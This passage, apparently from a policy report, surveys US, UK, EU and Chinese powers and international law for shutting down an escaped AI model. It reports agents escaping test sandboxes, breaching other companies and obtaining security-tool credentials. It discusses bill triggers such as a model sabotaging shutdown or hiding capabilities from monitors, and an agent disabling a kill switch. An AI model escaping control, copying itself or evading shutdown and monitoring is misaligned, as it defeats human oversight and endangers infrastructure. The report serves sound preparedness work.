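Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require companies to put government contracts first and can allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence. Officials could use the act to obtain computing power or a cloud company's engineers for the response. Using it to stop a service would be a stretch because it is a law about production, although the government might argue that it was allocating the service's chips to other work. The act also protects companies from liability for damage they cause by obeying an order. Most of its powers lapse unless Congress renews them.

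Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 is the closest thing in American law to a power to shut down the internet. It lets the president close radio stations in any national emergency, but wire communications only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor. Cables and internet exchanges would probably count as wire facilities, but the chips in a data centre might not. To use the power over wires, a president would also have to argue that an uncontrolled AI system amounts to a threat of war.

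The Department of Homeland Security can give emergency orders about computer systems, but only to civilian federal agencies. In December 2020, its cybersecurity agency, CISA, told them to disconnect or switch off SolarWinds software that Russian hackers had compromised, and to confirm by noon the next day that they had. A similar order could protect government computers from an escaped model, but it could not require a cloud company to act.

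An ordinary search warrant would probably be more useful than any of these laws for shutting down a single server. A judge can authorise agents to seize the disks, and the FBI has used warrants to remove malware from private machines.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a more specific power. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill went to committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

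The bill would make large AI companies maintain the ability to stop a model running, cut off all its users or particular accounts, and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules and would have to consider requiring a range of measures for use when there is evidence of a credible risk:

- slowing the model down, or limiting its users or computing power
- disabling one of its capabilities
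- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving services that depend on it to a backup system or an earlier version

An emergency order would require more than a credible risk. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the secretary would have to determine that one of four things had already happened:

- The model sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
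- It did something unintended that killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- It hid a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
- It pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The damage threshold is a tenth of the $1 billion in California's SB 53, and the other three triggers require no damage, so the government could act early. But the last trigger is so broad that it might cover a coding agent that rewrote a file it was supposed to leave alone. The order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should discourage a secretary from intervening in such a minor case, but a secretary who wanted to intervene would have a legal basis to do so.

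A company that received an order would have to preserve the weights and activity records, notify users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would then check compliance by audit or inspection. The company would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the secretary did not reply within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

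The secretary could fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order, ten times the maximum for other violations. The bill covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from the technology, so for the smallest of them, 25 days of maximum fines would equal a year of that revenue. The secretary could impose fines only after a hearing, so asking the Attorney General to seek a court order would probably be faster.

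### The bill and the July incident

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to both the OpenAI escape and the June order, though the bill might not have applied to either.

All four triggers cover only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the test ended when the agents left their sandbox. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and OpenAI could argue that the whole run qualified. Testers provoke bad behaviour on purpose, so some exclusion is necessary, but this one could exempt a common kind of escape. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic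 and Meta have all admitted that agents escaped test environments and breached other companies. Congress could fix this by excluding only tests that stay inside their controlled environment.

The bill's wording is also unclear about whether it would cover the main model involved. The bill applies to companies that give others access to an AI system whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power, but OpenAI never released the experimental model behind most of the July activity. The company's commercial products would probably bring it under the bill, and an order might then extend to its unreleased models.

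Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, which would have been too long to help in July. If the 15 days had started with OpenAI's alert on 19 July, the report would have been due on 3 August, five days after the company shut down the last related version of the model. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026), the EU's Code of Practice sets a limit of five days for serious cybersecurity breaches and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An order could still have helped after OpenAI came forward, because an audit might have found the version that the company had missed.

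The officials behind the June order feared that people would get around Fable's safeguards and misuse it. Such misuse does not make the model pursue a goal of its own, so none of the four triggers clearly applies, and Commerce would still have needed to rely on export law for the order.

In the four-state scenario, the bill's biggest weakness is that orders go to the company that offers the model. If the rented servers were in the United States, the cloud company would only be renting out chips and would not be selling access to the stolen model or earning the required revenue from it. An order would therefore go to the developer, which has already switched off its own copies. The secretary might be able to close this gap, because the bill requires annual updates to its definitions of covered companies and technology. Adding companies that rent out AI chips would help, though those companies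 would probably challenge the rule in court.

### The United Kingdom

Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets British ministers make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, which includes disruption of energy, money, communications or health services. These regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, so ministers could order a data centre to close or let officials seize its servers. The need must be urgent, the measures must be proportionate, and existing law must be too slow or too weak. A model that had only copied itself might not yet count as threatening serious damage. Ministers did not use these powers even in the Covid-19 pandemic, when Parliament passed a separate law.

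The act does not prepare data centres to carry out a shutdown order. *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (Sobel, 2026) proposed "last-resort powers" that would prepare them. Ministers could shut down a data centre, or an AI system in it, if the system had contributed to a security or operational failure that posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres used for AI would have to install the necessary equipment, maintain secure communication channels with ministers and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening, they would also have to report on the incident and act to prevent another. Eleven MPs supported the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, and the campaign group ControlAI backed it.

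The amendment has a gap similar to the American bill's. It applies to AI systems that a data centre makes available to many people in the UK or to providers of essential services. It would not cover a stolen copy acting on its own on a rented server and serving no users.

In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed similar powers in the House of Lords. The Cabinet Office answered on 11 September that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", as Lloyd (2026) reported in *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*. It said blocking a model in Britain would do little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed by Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also thought one country's switch would be mostly ineffective without the cooperation of providers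 and infrastructure, according to Monitor's *Britanski parlament zavrnil stikalo za izklop umetne inteligence* (2026).

That answer works well for a commercial model running in California but poorly for a copy running in a British data centre, because a foreign government would normally need British help to switch it off. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, made a related point in a post on X quoted by Computer Weekly, arguing that the UK is not truly sovereign on AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. But since the Civil Contingencies Act probably provides the legal power to order a shutdown in a severe emergency, the amendment's most valuable parts are its provisions for equipment, secure channels and exercises.

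The government then made some concessions to its critics. On 12 October, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that officials were planning how to respond when AI agents cause serious harm (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). They were also considering how the bill could deal with loss of control, for instance through reports of near misses. A government amendment followed on 19 October. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and penalise companies that refused. A foreign developer could be covered if a British energy company or data centre used its model.

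None of these is a power to switch a model off. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still listed the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment among ten critical gaps in the UK's AI safety framework.

The government's changes could also limit cooperation with other countries. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, they would restrict international information sharing to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes (the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand). British regulators might then need another channel to warn Japan or India about an escaped model.

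The bill's existing provisions may be more useful in an emergency. They would let ministers give directions to regulated organisations, including large data centres, when a threat to their systems endangers national security. When the government introduced the bill in November 2025, it gave isolating a high-risk system as an example of such a direction. The UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) shows that the government later proposed adding directions about particular vendors. But whether the bill covers a data centre depends mainly on its electrical capacity, so a small hosting company with dozens of eight-chip servers might escape regulation. Baroness Kidron proposed letting the regulator, Ofcom, include smaller sites if an incident there could seriously affect the economy or society.

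The bill would require regulated organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and give fuller details within 72. The House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the bill is due back in the Lords on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Until it becomes law, ministers have to rely on older powers.

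### The European Union

The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that the developer of a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform a wide range of tasks) reduce a serious risk, restrict access to the model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, just after the OpenAI incident. The Digital Omnibus amendments, adopted earlier that summer, mainly delayed the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems and did not postpone these powers.

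The European Commission's procedure resembles a product recall more than an emergency order. The Commission has to evaluate the model and find serious, substantiated grounds for concern about a risk to the whole EU before it can demand measures to reduce that risk. The developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond. In urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the developer afterwards, but nobody has tested how quickly it could complete the other steps. The developer can challenge a decision in the EU's General Court, but must comply in the meantime unless the court suspends the decision.

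The AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it would have been hard to apply to OpenAI's unreleased model. The Commission's powers are directed at the developer, so they would not help stop a stolen copy on a rented server in Frankfurt.

Authorities could reach that server through the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, which lets national regulators give cloud and data-centre companies binding instructions to prevent or remedy an incident. A cloud company normally answers to the regulator in the country of its main EU establishment, not the one where the server is. The German regulator might therefore have to ask its counterpart in Ireland or Luxembourg to order a pause in Frankfurt. German police with a warrant could be faster, because each member state keeps its own criminal law and emergency powers.

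### China

China has the broadest powers over networks. Its Cybersecurity Law lets the State Council, the country's cabinet, restrict communications in a particular region to protect national security and public order during a major incident. The authorities showed they could do this on a large scale in 2009, before the law existed, when they cut most of Xinjiang off from the internet for about ten months after riots in the regional capital.

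China's Emergency Response Law lets local governments close sites, suspend businesses and restrict the use of equipment that could make an emergency worse. Chinese regulators can also order a generative AI service to suspend operations, and order technical measures against foreign services that break China's rules.

China has started to include AI in its emergency planning, according to Zhang and colleagues. The National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as matters for monitoring and prevention. The TC260 guide for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four severity levels, and covers preparation, warning, response and recovery. But Zhang and colleagues find that China's AI rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. A provincial official facing an escaped model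 would have ample power to close a data centre but little guidance on when to do so.

Chinese orders would also have limited effect on Chinese models abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights. The Chinese government could stop a developer's own service, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

### The powers compared

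The table covers only laws in force. The speeds are rough estimates that assume officials already have evidence and a draft order.

| Power | Who can use it | Trigger | Target | Speed | Appeal | Reach abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: International Emergency Economic Powers Act | President | National emergency over a largely foreign threat | Transactions involving foreign property | Hours to days | Federal courts | US companies' operations abroad |
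| US: Defense Production Act | President | Needs of national defence | Companies' contracts, services and facilities | Days | Federal courts | Little |
| US: Section 706 | President | War or threat of war, for wire networks | Communications facilities | Hours to days | Federal courts, with a right to compensation | None |
| US: emergency cyber directives | Secretary of Homeland Security | Threat to federal systems | Civilian federal agencies | About a day | No special procedure | Federal systems only |
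| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if delay would be serious | Threat of serious damage | Almost anyone in the UK | Hours to days | Courts, and a vote in Parliament | None |
| EU: AI Act | European Commission | Breach of the Act or serious EU-wide risk | Developers of general-purpose models | Days to weeks | EU General Court | Foreign developers, but only for the EU market |
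| EU: NIS2 Directive | National regulators | Cyber incident or breach of security duties | Cloud, network and data-centre companies | Hours to days | National courts | Depends on where the company is established |
| China: Cybersecurity Law | State Council | Major incident affecting security and public order | Networks in a region | Hours | Very limited | Communications between the region and other countries |
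| China: Emergency Response Law | Local and national governments | Declared emergency | Sites, equipment and businesses | Hours | Administrative review or a lawsuit | None |

In state B's position, any of these governments could probably find a legal way to stop the rented server. It might not need to, because a willing cloud company could pause the server under its own contract. An order would matter more if the company refused, or if B wanted to pause a whole data centre and the company feared lawsuits from other customers.

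The servers in State C are harder for B to shut down. If B were the United States and an American company owned the servers in both countries, the president could pressure the company at home to pause its machines in C, but the company might break C's law by obeying. A British minister using the Civil Contingencies Act could not do this and would have to contact C's government.

### Objections and safeguards

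A power to stop AI models could become a way to punish a company or its users. Critics suspected that the June order was used this way. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an emergency order could include suspending accounts that the secretary considered likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. The suspension would have to be proportionate to an actual incident, but the order would have no expiry date. Smith similarly objects to the British government's October amendment, which would give ministers broad discretion and which Parliament had little time to examine.

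Time limits and outside review are the usual protections. Emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act expire after 30 days at most, and lapse sooner unless both Houses of Parliament approve them within seven days of receiving them. Sobel's amendment would make ministers explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days. The American bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. Congress could add one, and could also make a shutdown order expire after a few days unless a court agreed to extend it.

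Supporters of the bill point to a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters wanted developers to have a guaranteed ability to shut down their models. The poll is good evidence that people want a shutdown switch, but weaker evidence about whether they would trust a cabinet secretary to use it.

Officials could also stop the wrong system. The American bill limits the damage by offering milder steps than a shutdown and requiring the company to preserve the weights so it can restart the model. Sobel's amendment would let the High Court cancel an order and award compensation, which the American bill does not offer. Compensation would also make companies less reluctant to obey a doubtful order quickly.

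The shutdown mechanism would be a target. False orders would be as serious a risk as false warnings, and an agent with administrator access might disable the mechanism. In July, OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for a security tool. Operators would therefore need to keep the controls away from the machines that run the model and check every order through a separate channel. Regular exercises would show whether night staff checked orders this way.

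Stopping a model could also harm people who depend on it, such as patients in a hospital that uses it to sort urgent cases. The American bill would have the secretary consider this risk and the use of backups. An earlier version of the same model would be the easiest replacement, but it might share the fault that caused the emergency. A different company's model would be safer if the hospital had already tested it.

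Foreign suppliers add another difficulty. Mark Boost, head of the British cloud company Civo, told ITPro that dependence on foreign technology gives other countries a "kill switch" over British infrastructure. ITPro also cites a Proton survey in which 74% of respondents worried about losing access to services. Both companies have an interest in the argument because they sell alternatives to the big American providers, but the British users who lost access to Fable in June had this problem. A British law could require hospitals to keep a working backup, though it could not stop the US government from switching off the model they normally use.

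## International law on acting abroad and on helping other states

A government can order a cloud company in its own territory to shut down a server. To shut down a server in another country, it normally needs that country's consent or a legal excuse for acting without it. No treaty covers emergency action against an escaped AI model, so lawyers would have to apply general rules that states developed for other dangers.

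Many of these rules are in the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), written by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but Arimatsu and Schmitt (2021), in *The Plea of Necessity*, consider them a generally reliable statement of customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states. A state is responsible when its conduct breaches an international obligation. Six circumstances can excuse a breach, and four matter here: consent, countermeasures, necessity and self-defence.

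The *Tallinn Manual 2.0 on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations* applies these rules to computer networks. A group of experts wrote it, with Schmitt as editor, mainly for governments' legal advisers, and it is not legally binding. Governments' published positions carry more weight because states make customary law through their practice and what they accept as binding.

### Acting with consent

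If B's government allows investigators from A to log in to the rented server and remove the weights, the investigators do not violate B's sovereignty as long as they stay within that permission. Copying other customers' files would exceed the permission.

A cloud company cannot consent for the state, but it can itself pause the server. If it does so after a call from the developer in A, no foreign official has acted in B and no government has to consent. This is the quickest lawful route in B and C.

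The Budapest Convention, the main cybercrime treaty, also lets investigators in one member state read data stored in another if someone with lawful authority to disclose the data voluntarily agrees. A business whose account the agents had hijacked could let investigators read its own files. This exception does not allow investigators to delete anything.

Governments could also consent in advance. A and B could agree which officials may approve a request at night, what foreign investigators may do and when the permission expires. France asked each government separately in the PlugX case, and advance consent would avoid that delay.

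### Whether remote interference breaches sovereignty

If D refuses, the other governments might consider entering the server remotely to stop the model. Lawyers disagree about whether this would break any rule of international law.

The British government denies that remote interference is unlawful merely because it affects another state's territory. CCDCOE's *National position of the United Kingdom (2018)* (2018) reproduces a speech in which the attorney general, Jeremy Wright, accepted the ban on intervening in other states' affairs but saw no further rule specific to cyberspace. Britain has since repeated this view. Norway's 2021 position, which CCDCOE also reproduces, treats sovereignty as a rule that a cyber operation can break, depending on the operation's nature, scale and consequences.

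Most NATO members take a position closer to Norway's. ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations* summarises a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, who found that 27 of the 32 allies had published a position or joined an EU declaration. Most would probably regard an operation that caused injury or physical damage abroad as a breach of sovereignty, regard one with negligible effects as lawful, and judge anything in between case by case.

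Stopping a model on one server is an in-between case. Switzerland asks whether an operation violates a state's territorial integrity or usurps a function of its government. Slowing the server's connection would do little damage, but searching computers and seizing data are normally jobs for D's police, so D could object even to an operation that did little damage. Wiping the disks would be harder to defend as negligible interference.

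The ban on intervention is less of an obstacle. It forbids coercing another state over matters that it is free to decide for itself, such as its political or economic system. Manipulating a foreign election is a common example. Removing stolen weights from a rented machine would not normally coerce D's government, but disabling D's government networks until D handed over the server could.

### What D owes other states

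In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and had given no warning. Lawyers cite the case for a state's duty, often called due diligence, not to knowingly let its territory be used to violate other states' rights.

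The court did not assume that Albania knew simply because it controlled the waters, but it accepted indirect evidence of knowledge. Likewise, D would not be in breach just because a copy of the model was running on its territory. The Tallinn experts thought the duty extended to what a state should have known, but did not think it required states to monitor their networks for unknown threats.

If A warned D and supplied the server's address, the time the weights arrived and evidence of attacks, D could no longer claim ignorance. A vague warning about a dangerous AI somewhere in the country would have much less legal effect.

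Under the Tallinn Manual's version of the duty, D would then have to take all feasible measures to end cyber operations that seriously harm other states and affect their rights. Pausing one identified server is feasible for almost any government, but finding an unregistered copy in a private building may not be. According to Arimatsu and Schmitt, a state that lacks the means to stop an operation does not breach the duty and does not have to accept foreign help. A copy that had not yet harmed anyone might not trigger the duty.

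Most NATO allies consider due diligence binding in cyberspace, but Britain and the United States do not think it has become binding. Israel has also rejected it as binding. If the United States accused D of breaching the duty, D could answer that the United States does not accept the duty.

Due diligence concerns D's own failure to act, which is separate from whether the model's acts can be attributed to D. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* points out that an AI agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and that states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) discusses an easier case, in which an army or another state body deploys the system and the state is responsible however autonomous the system is. If a private group deploys it, the state is responsible only if it had effective control,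 and the ICJ found in 1986 that financing and equipping a group was not enough.

An escaped model fits neither description. The article on control also refers to "a person or group of persons", which does not clearly include a model acting alone. Sayapin (2026), in *International Law for a Fragile World*, argues that autonomous systems change the conditions for attributing responsibility. D could still become responsible for the model's acts if its intelligence service took over the servers or its government adopted those acts as its own.

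A has obligations too, because the escape began there. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already requires states to regulate potentially catastrophic AI, even without scientific agreement about the danger. If so, a government that ignored its developer's poor security might itself have breached international law.

### Countermeasures

If D received a clear warning and did nothing, the states under attack could consider countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts intended to make D meet its obligations. States may take them only if D has broken international law, so the case for them probably fails if D cannot stop the server or if due diligence is not binding.

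The injured state must first call on D to comply, then announce its decision to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. In an emergency it may postpone the announcement and the offer, but not the call to comply. The countermeasures cannot involve force or violate fundamental human rights. They should be as reversible as possible and must stop once D has met its obligations.

Countermeasures are meant to induce a state to meet its legal obligations. Cutting off a service that D values would put that kind of pressure on its government. Arimatsu and Schmitt accept that countermeasures can include hacking back, but a strict lawyer might object that entering the server and stopping the model does D's job for it rather than inducing D to act.

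A countermeasure must also be proportionate to the injury already suffered. If the copy in D has stolen ten passwords from B but could soon disable a power grid, B must measure its response mainly against the theft. B cannot take countermeasures before D has committed a breach, and it acts at its own risk if it wrongly concludes that D has committed one. B could make this mistake if, for example, D's police were preparing to seize the server when B entered it.

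It is also unclear whether A could take countermeasures on B's behalf. Estonia has argued that states may do this for an injured state, while France has argued that they may not. The disagreement matters because B may be the injured state while A has the engineers who know the model.

### Necessity when D has done nothing wrong

A plea of necessity does not require a hostile state or a breach by D. In March 1967 the Liberian oil tanker Torrey Canyon ran aground outside British territorial waters and began leaking oil. After other attempts to protect the coast had failed, Britain bombed the ship to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification, but no government protested, and lawyers now cite the case as an example of necessity.

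Article 25 of the *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* allows a state to plead necessity only if its act was the sole way to protect an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril. The act also cannot seriously impair an essential interest of the affected states or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation.

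Electricity, water and banking would probably qualify as essential interests, and the Dutch government has given all three as examples. The German government has said that large-scale disruption can create a grave peril even without physical injury. A threat to a power grid would therefore be a much stronger basis for action than the theft of a company's software.

The danger must also be likely on the evidence available. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case of 1997, Hungary had abandoned work on dams it was building with Czechoslovakia, partly over environmental risks. The ICJ accepted in principle that a state can plead necessity, but found the danger too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways to deal with it. The court added that even a distant danger can be imminent if it is certain and inevitable.

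The Tallinn experts went further and accepted that a state may act at its last opportunity to prevent a serious attack. This could allow a state to act before a model spreads beyond the machines investigators have identified. But B would still need more evidence that serious harm was likely than the model having copied itself. Acting early is technically easier, but B would have less evidence to justify it.

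The uncertainty about D's servers matters legally because of the "only way" requirement. If the servers only relay traffic, pausing the copies in B and C would be enough, and B would not need to enter D's territory. B must also use any effective lawful alternative, even if it is more expensive. Most of the Tallinn experts thought this included accepting lawful help from other states, while a minority would consider only what the threatened state could do itself.

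D's essential interests also limit the operation. If the server also hosts a hospital's patient records, B cannot rely on necessity to shut down the whole machine when this would seriously impair the hospital's care. Arimatsu and Schmitt interpret this condition to mean that B cannot seriously impair D's essential interests even if B faces a much greater danger.

A state cannot plead necessity if it made more than a minor contribution to the danger. This is a particular problem for A, which might have approved the model's release, funded its developer or ignored warnings about security. The ICJ rejected Hungary's plea of necessity partly because Hungary had helped create the situation. B and C would usually have a stronger case, although A knows most about the model.

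Whether A could assist B depends on how lawyers understand necessity. If necessity makes B's act lawful, A should be able to help within the limits B sets, but if it only excuses B from responsibility for an unlawful act, A might still be responsible for its part. Arimatsu and Schmitt find no settled state practice on this. *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* is more critical, and describes the Tallinn Manual's rule on necessity as clear and convincing only at first glance.

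A state that successfully pleads necessity may still have to pay for the damage. The Articles leave the question of compensation open, and Hungary accepted before the ICJ that necessity would not free it from a duty to compensate its partner. B could make its operation easier to accept by offering to pay customers in D who lost service.

### Self-defence against a system acting for no state

Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack. A cyber operation that killed people or destroyed equipment could qualify as one. The ICJ counts only the gravest uses of force as armed attacks, while the United States counts every unlawful use of force. France has accepted that a cyber operation without physical damage could justify self-defence. By 2021 no state had relied on self-defence to answer a cyber operation, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt.

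A further problem with an escaped model is that there may be no state behind the attack. After 11 September 2001, the United States and its allies invoked self-defence against al-Qaeda, but the ICJ remained reluctant to extend the right to attacks without a clear connection to a state. The United States argues that it may act in a country that is "unwilling or unable" to stop attackers there. France rejects that argument for cyber operations.

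The debate about groups like al-Qaeda assumes human attackers with a target in mind. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ considered whether the attacks that the United States blamed on Iran had been aimed specifically at the United States. A model that damages a hospital while looking for computing power may not be targeting any state. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) warns that tests of intention may depend on information that does not exist, and finds that international law increasingly relies on objective criteria. If courts looked mainly at effects, a deadly power cut that nobody ordered could count as an armed attack, but no international court has decided this question.

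Any force would also have to be necessary and proportionate. *Necessity and Proportionality in the Cyber Context* (O'Meara, 2025) examines these limits. B could not bomb a data centre if pausing one server would end the attack. It would also have to report its action to the Security Council. Calling the incident an armed attack could lead D to expect a military response, so a narrow operation justified by necessity would usually be safer.

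| Legal basis | Must D have broken the law? | Main condition | Main obstacle in the scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | No | D gives valid permission | D refuses |
| Countermeasures | Yes | D has breached an obligation to the injured state | States disagree about due diligence |
| Necessity | No | No other way to avert a grave and imminent peril | Proving the danger before serious harm occurs |
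| Self-defence | Disputed | An armed attack is under way or imminent | The model may act for no state and cause too little damage |

### Help under the cybercrime treaties

No general rule of international law obliges states to help one another in every emergency. Due diligence may require B and C to stop the servers on their own territory, but a duty to search for evidence or send it to A usually comes from a treaty.

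The Budapest Convention has the most established network of contact points. Papua New Guinea became its 82nd party in May 2026, according to CADE's *Papua New Guinea joins Budapest Convention on cybercrime* (2026). Each party must maintain a contact point available day and night to give technical advice and help preserve data and collect evidence. A could ask B's contact point to preserve the rented server's records for at least 60 days while prosecutors prepared a formal request.

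Preserving records would not stop the model, so A would have to rely on B's own powers or request a seizure. The convention requires its parties to have the power to remove seized data or make it inaccessible, so a seizure request could cover the weights. But in 2014, the committee of parties to the convention found that formal requests usually took six to 24 months to answer. The convention requires faster answers when data could disappear, but sets no deadline in hours.

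The convention lets A send B information that might help B's investigation without waiting for a request. The parties adopted guidance on this kind of sharing in June 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Milestones*. The developer's logs could therefore reach B's police during the first day if A's law allowed disclosure.

The convention requires a criminal investigation, but not a named suspect. Hugging Face could report the July intrusion to the police because somebody might have committed a crime. If police concluded that no person had intended the intrusion, the usual hacking offence would no longer apply. They might still investigate a company or employee for another offence, such as criminal negligence, but only if national law included it.

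The Second Protocol to the convention would speed up some requests. It provides for emergency cooperation, joint investigations and direct requests to service providers for subscriber information. The protocol needs five ratifications to enter into force. On 15 April 2026, Costa Rica became the fourth country to ratify it, according to the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation that oversees the convention.

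Its emergency rules apply when someone's life or safety is at significant and imminent risk. A model that had only copied itself might not qualify. The ordinary procedure allows up to 45 days to serve a foreign order on a provider, which then has 20 days to hand over subscriber information or 45 days to hand over traffic data. This procedure could help investigators find out who rented a server, but it is too slow to stop a system that can copy itself in minutes.

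The UN Convention against Cybercrime could eventually reach more countries than the Budapest Convention. China and Russia, for example, have signed the UN convention but are not parties to the Budapest one. The UN convention would also create a round-the-clock contact network (CADE's *UN Convention against Cybercrime opens for signature in Hanoi*). By April 2026, 75 countries had signed it (People's Army Newspaper's *Top leader signs decision ratifying Hanoi Convention*). But when Viet Nam ratified it that month, it was only the third country to do so, after Qatar and Azerbaijan (Viet Nam News' *Viet Nam deposits instrument of ratification for UN Convention against Cybercrime*). The treaty will enter into force 90 days after the 40th ratification.

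This convention also focuses on crime. It might give A a contact in D where none exists today, but it would not create a general duty to shut down a machine that had malfunctioned without any crime. Even if D joined, it could refuse a particular request on grounds such as national security.

### Help within the European Union

EU rules set shorter deadlines and cover some events that are not crimes. A 2013 directive on attacks against information systems requires national contact points to answer urgent requests within eight hours. The answer need only indicate whether help will follow, in what form and roughly when. Even that could save A from waiting a day to learn whether anyone had read its request.

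EU rules on electronic evidence, which have applied since August 2026, let judicial authorities in one member state order a provider in another to hand over data. The provider normally has ten days, or eight hours in an emergency that threatens life or safety. The orders are part of criminal proceedings, so they share the Budapest Convention's weakness if nobody committed a crime. They also do not authorise a shutdown.

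The Cyber Solidarity Act of 2025 is better suited to an uncontrolled AI system. It created a reserve of private cybersecurity companies that can help member states with serious incidents. Requests must receive an answer within 48 hours, and the incident does not have to involve a criminal suspect. Specialists from the reserve could clean hijacked machines and restore services, but they would need the affected state's cooperation.

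The EU treaties also contain a solidarity clause, which requires the EU and its members to help a member state that asks for help with a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster. A disaster caused by AI could qualify even without a culprit. A separate clause requires members to assist a member state suffering armed aggression. France invoked it after the Paris terrorist attacks of November 2015, so there is a precedent for using it after violence by a non-state group. Neither clause would authorise the EU to enter a server in D.

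| Arrangement | Event with no known suspect | Event that is known not to be a crime | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budapest formal assistance | Yes | No | Usually 6 to 24 months in 2014 |
| Budapest contact network | Yes | No | Available at any hour, but no fixed deadline |
| Second Protocol, not in force in April 2026 | Yes | No | Faster in emergencies, otherwise weeks or months |
| UN Convention, not yet in force | Yes | No | No fixed emergency deadline |
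| EU contact points for cyberattacks | Yes | No | Initial answer within 8 hours |
| EU electronic evidence orders | Yes | No | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency |
| EU cybersecurity reserve | Yes | Yes | Answer within 48 hours |

If A, B and C were all EU members, A could expect an initial answer before the next morning. If they relied only on ordinary mutual assistance, the emergency would probably be over before the formal papers arrived. In both cases, a call between technical teams could lead to a voluntary suspension sooner, and the formal request could follow to secure the evidence.

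### A lawful operation against state D

Suppose agents in D are attacking B's electricity network. B has a better legal case than A because B did not contribute to the escape and faces the danger directly. B and C would first pause the copies on their own territory. If the attacks then stopped, the servers in D had probably only relayed traffic, and B would have little reason to enter them. If the attacks continued, B would have evidence that D held a full copy.

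B would meanwhile send D the server's address and evidence of the attacks, and ask D to pause the machine within a few hours. B would also offer technical help and explain what it might do if D refused. The deadline should depend on the danger. If engineers expected a power failure within two hours, B could not reasonably give D until the next day.

B and C could also block the server's traffic at their own borders. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, lets members suspend international services if they notify the other members. Blocking one address would usually be lawful even if D had not breached any obligation. Blocking all of D's traffic would be harder to defend under trade agreements or human rights law, and would make it harder to reach the people who could stop the server.

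If D refused and the attacks continued, B's officials could enter that server and stop the model's processes. They should leave other customers' programs running and avoid damaging the hardware. Encrypting the weights and keeping the key would make the copy unusable while preserving evidence. Wiping or permanently disabling the machine would be riskier, because some lawyers would treat a permanent loss of function as a use of force. The Tallinn experts could not agree on whether necessity can ever excuse force.

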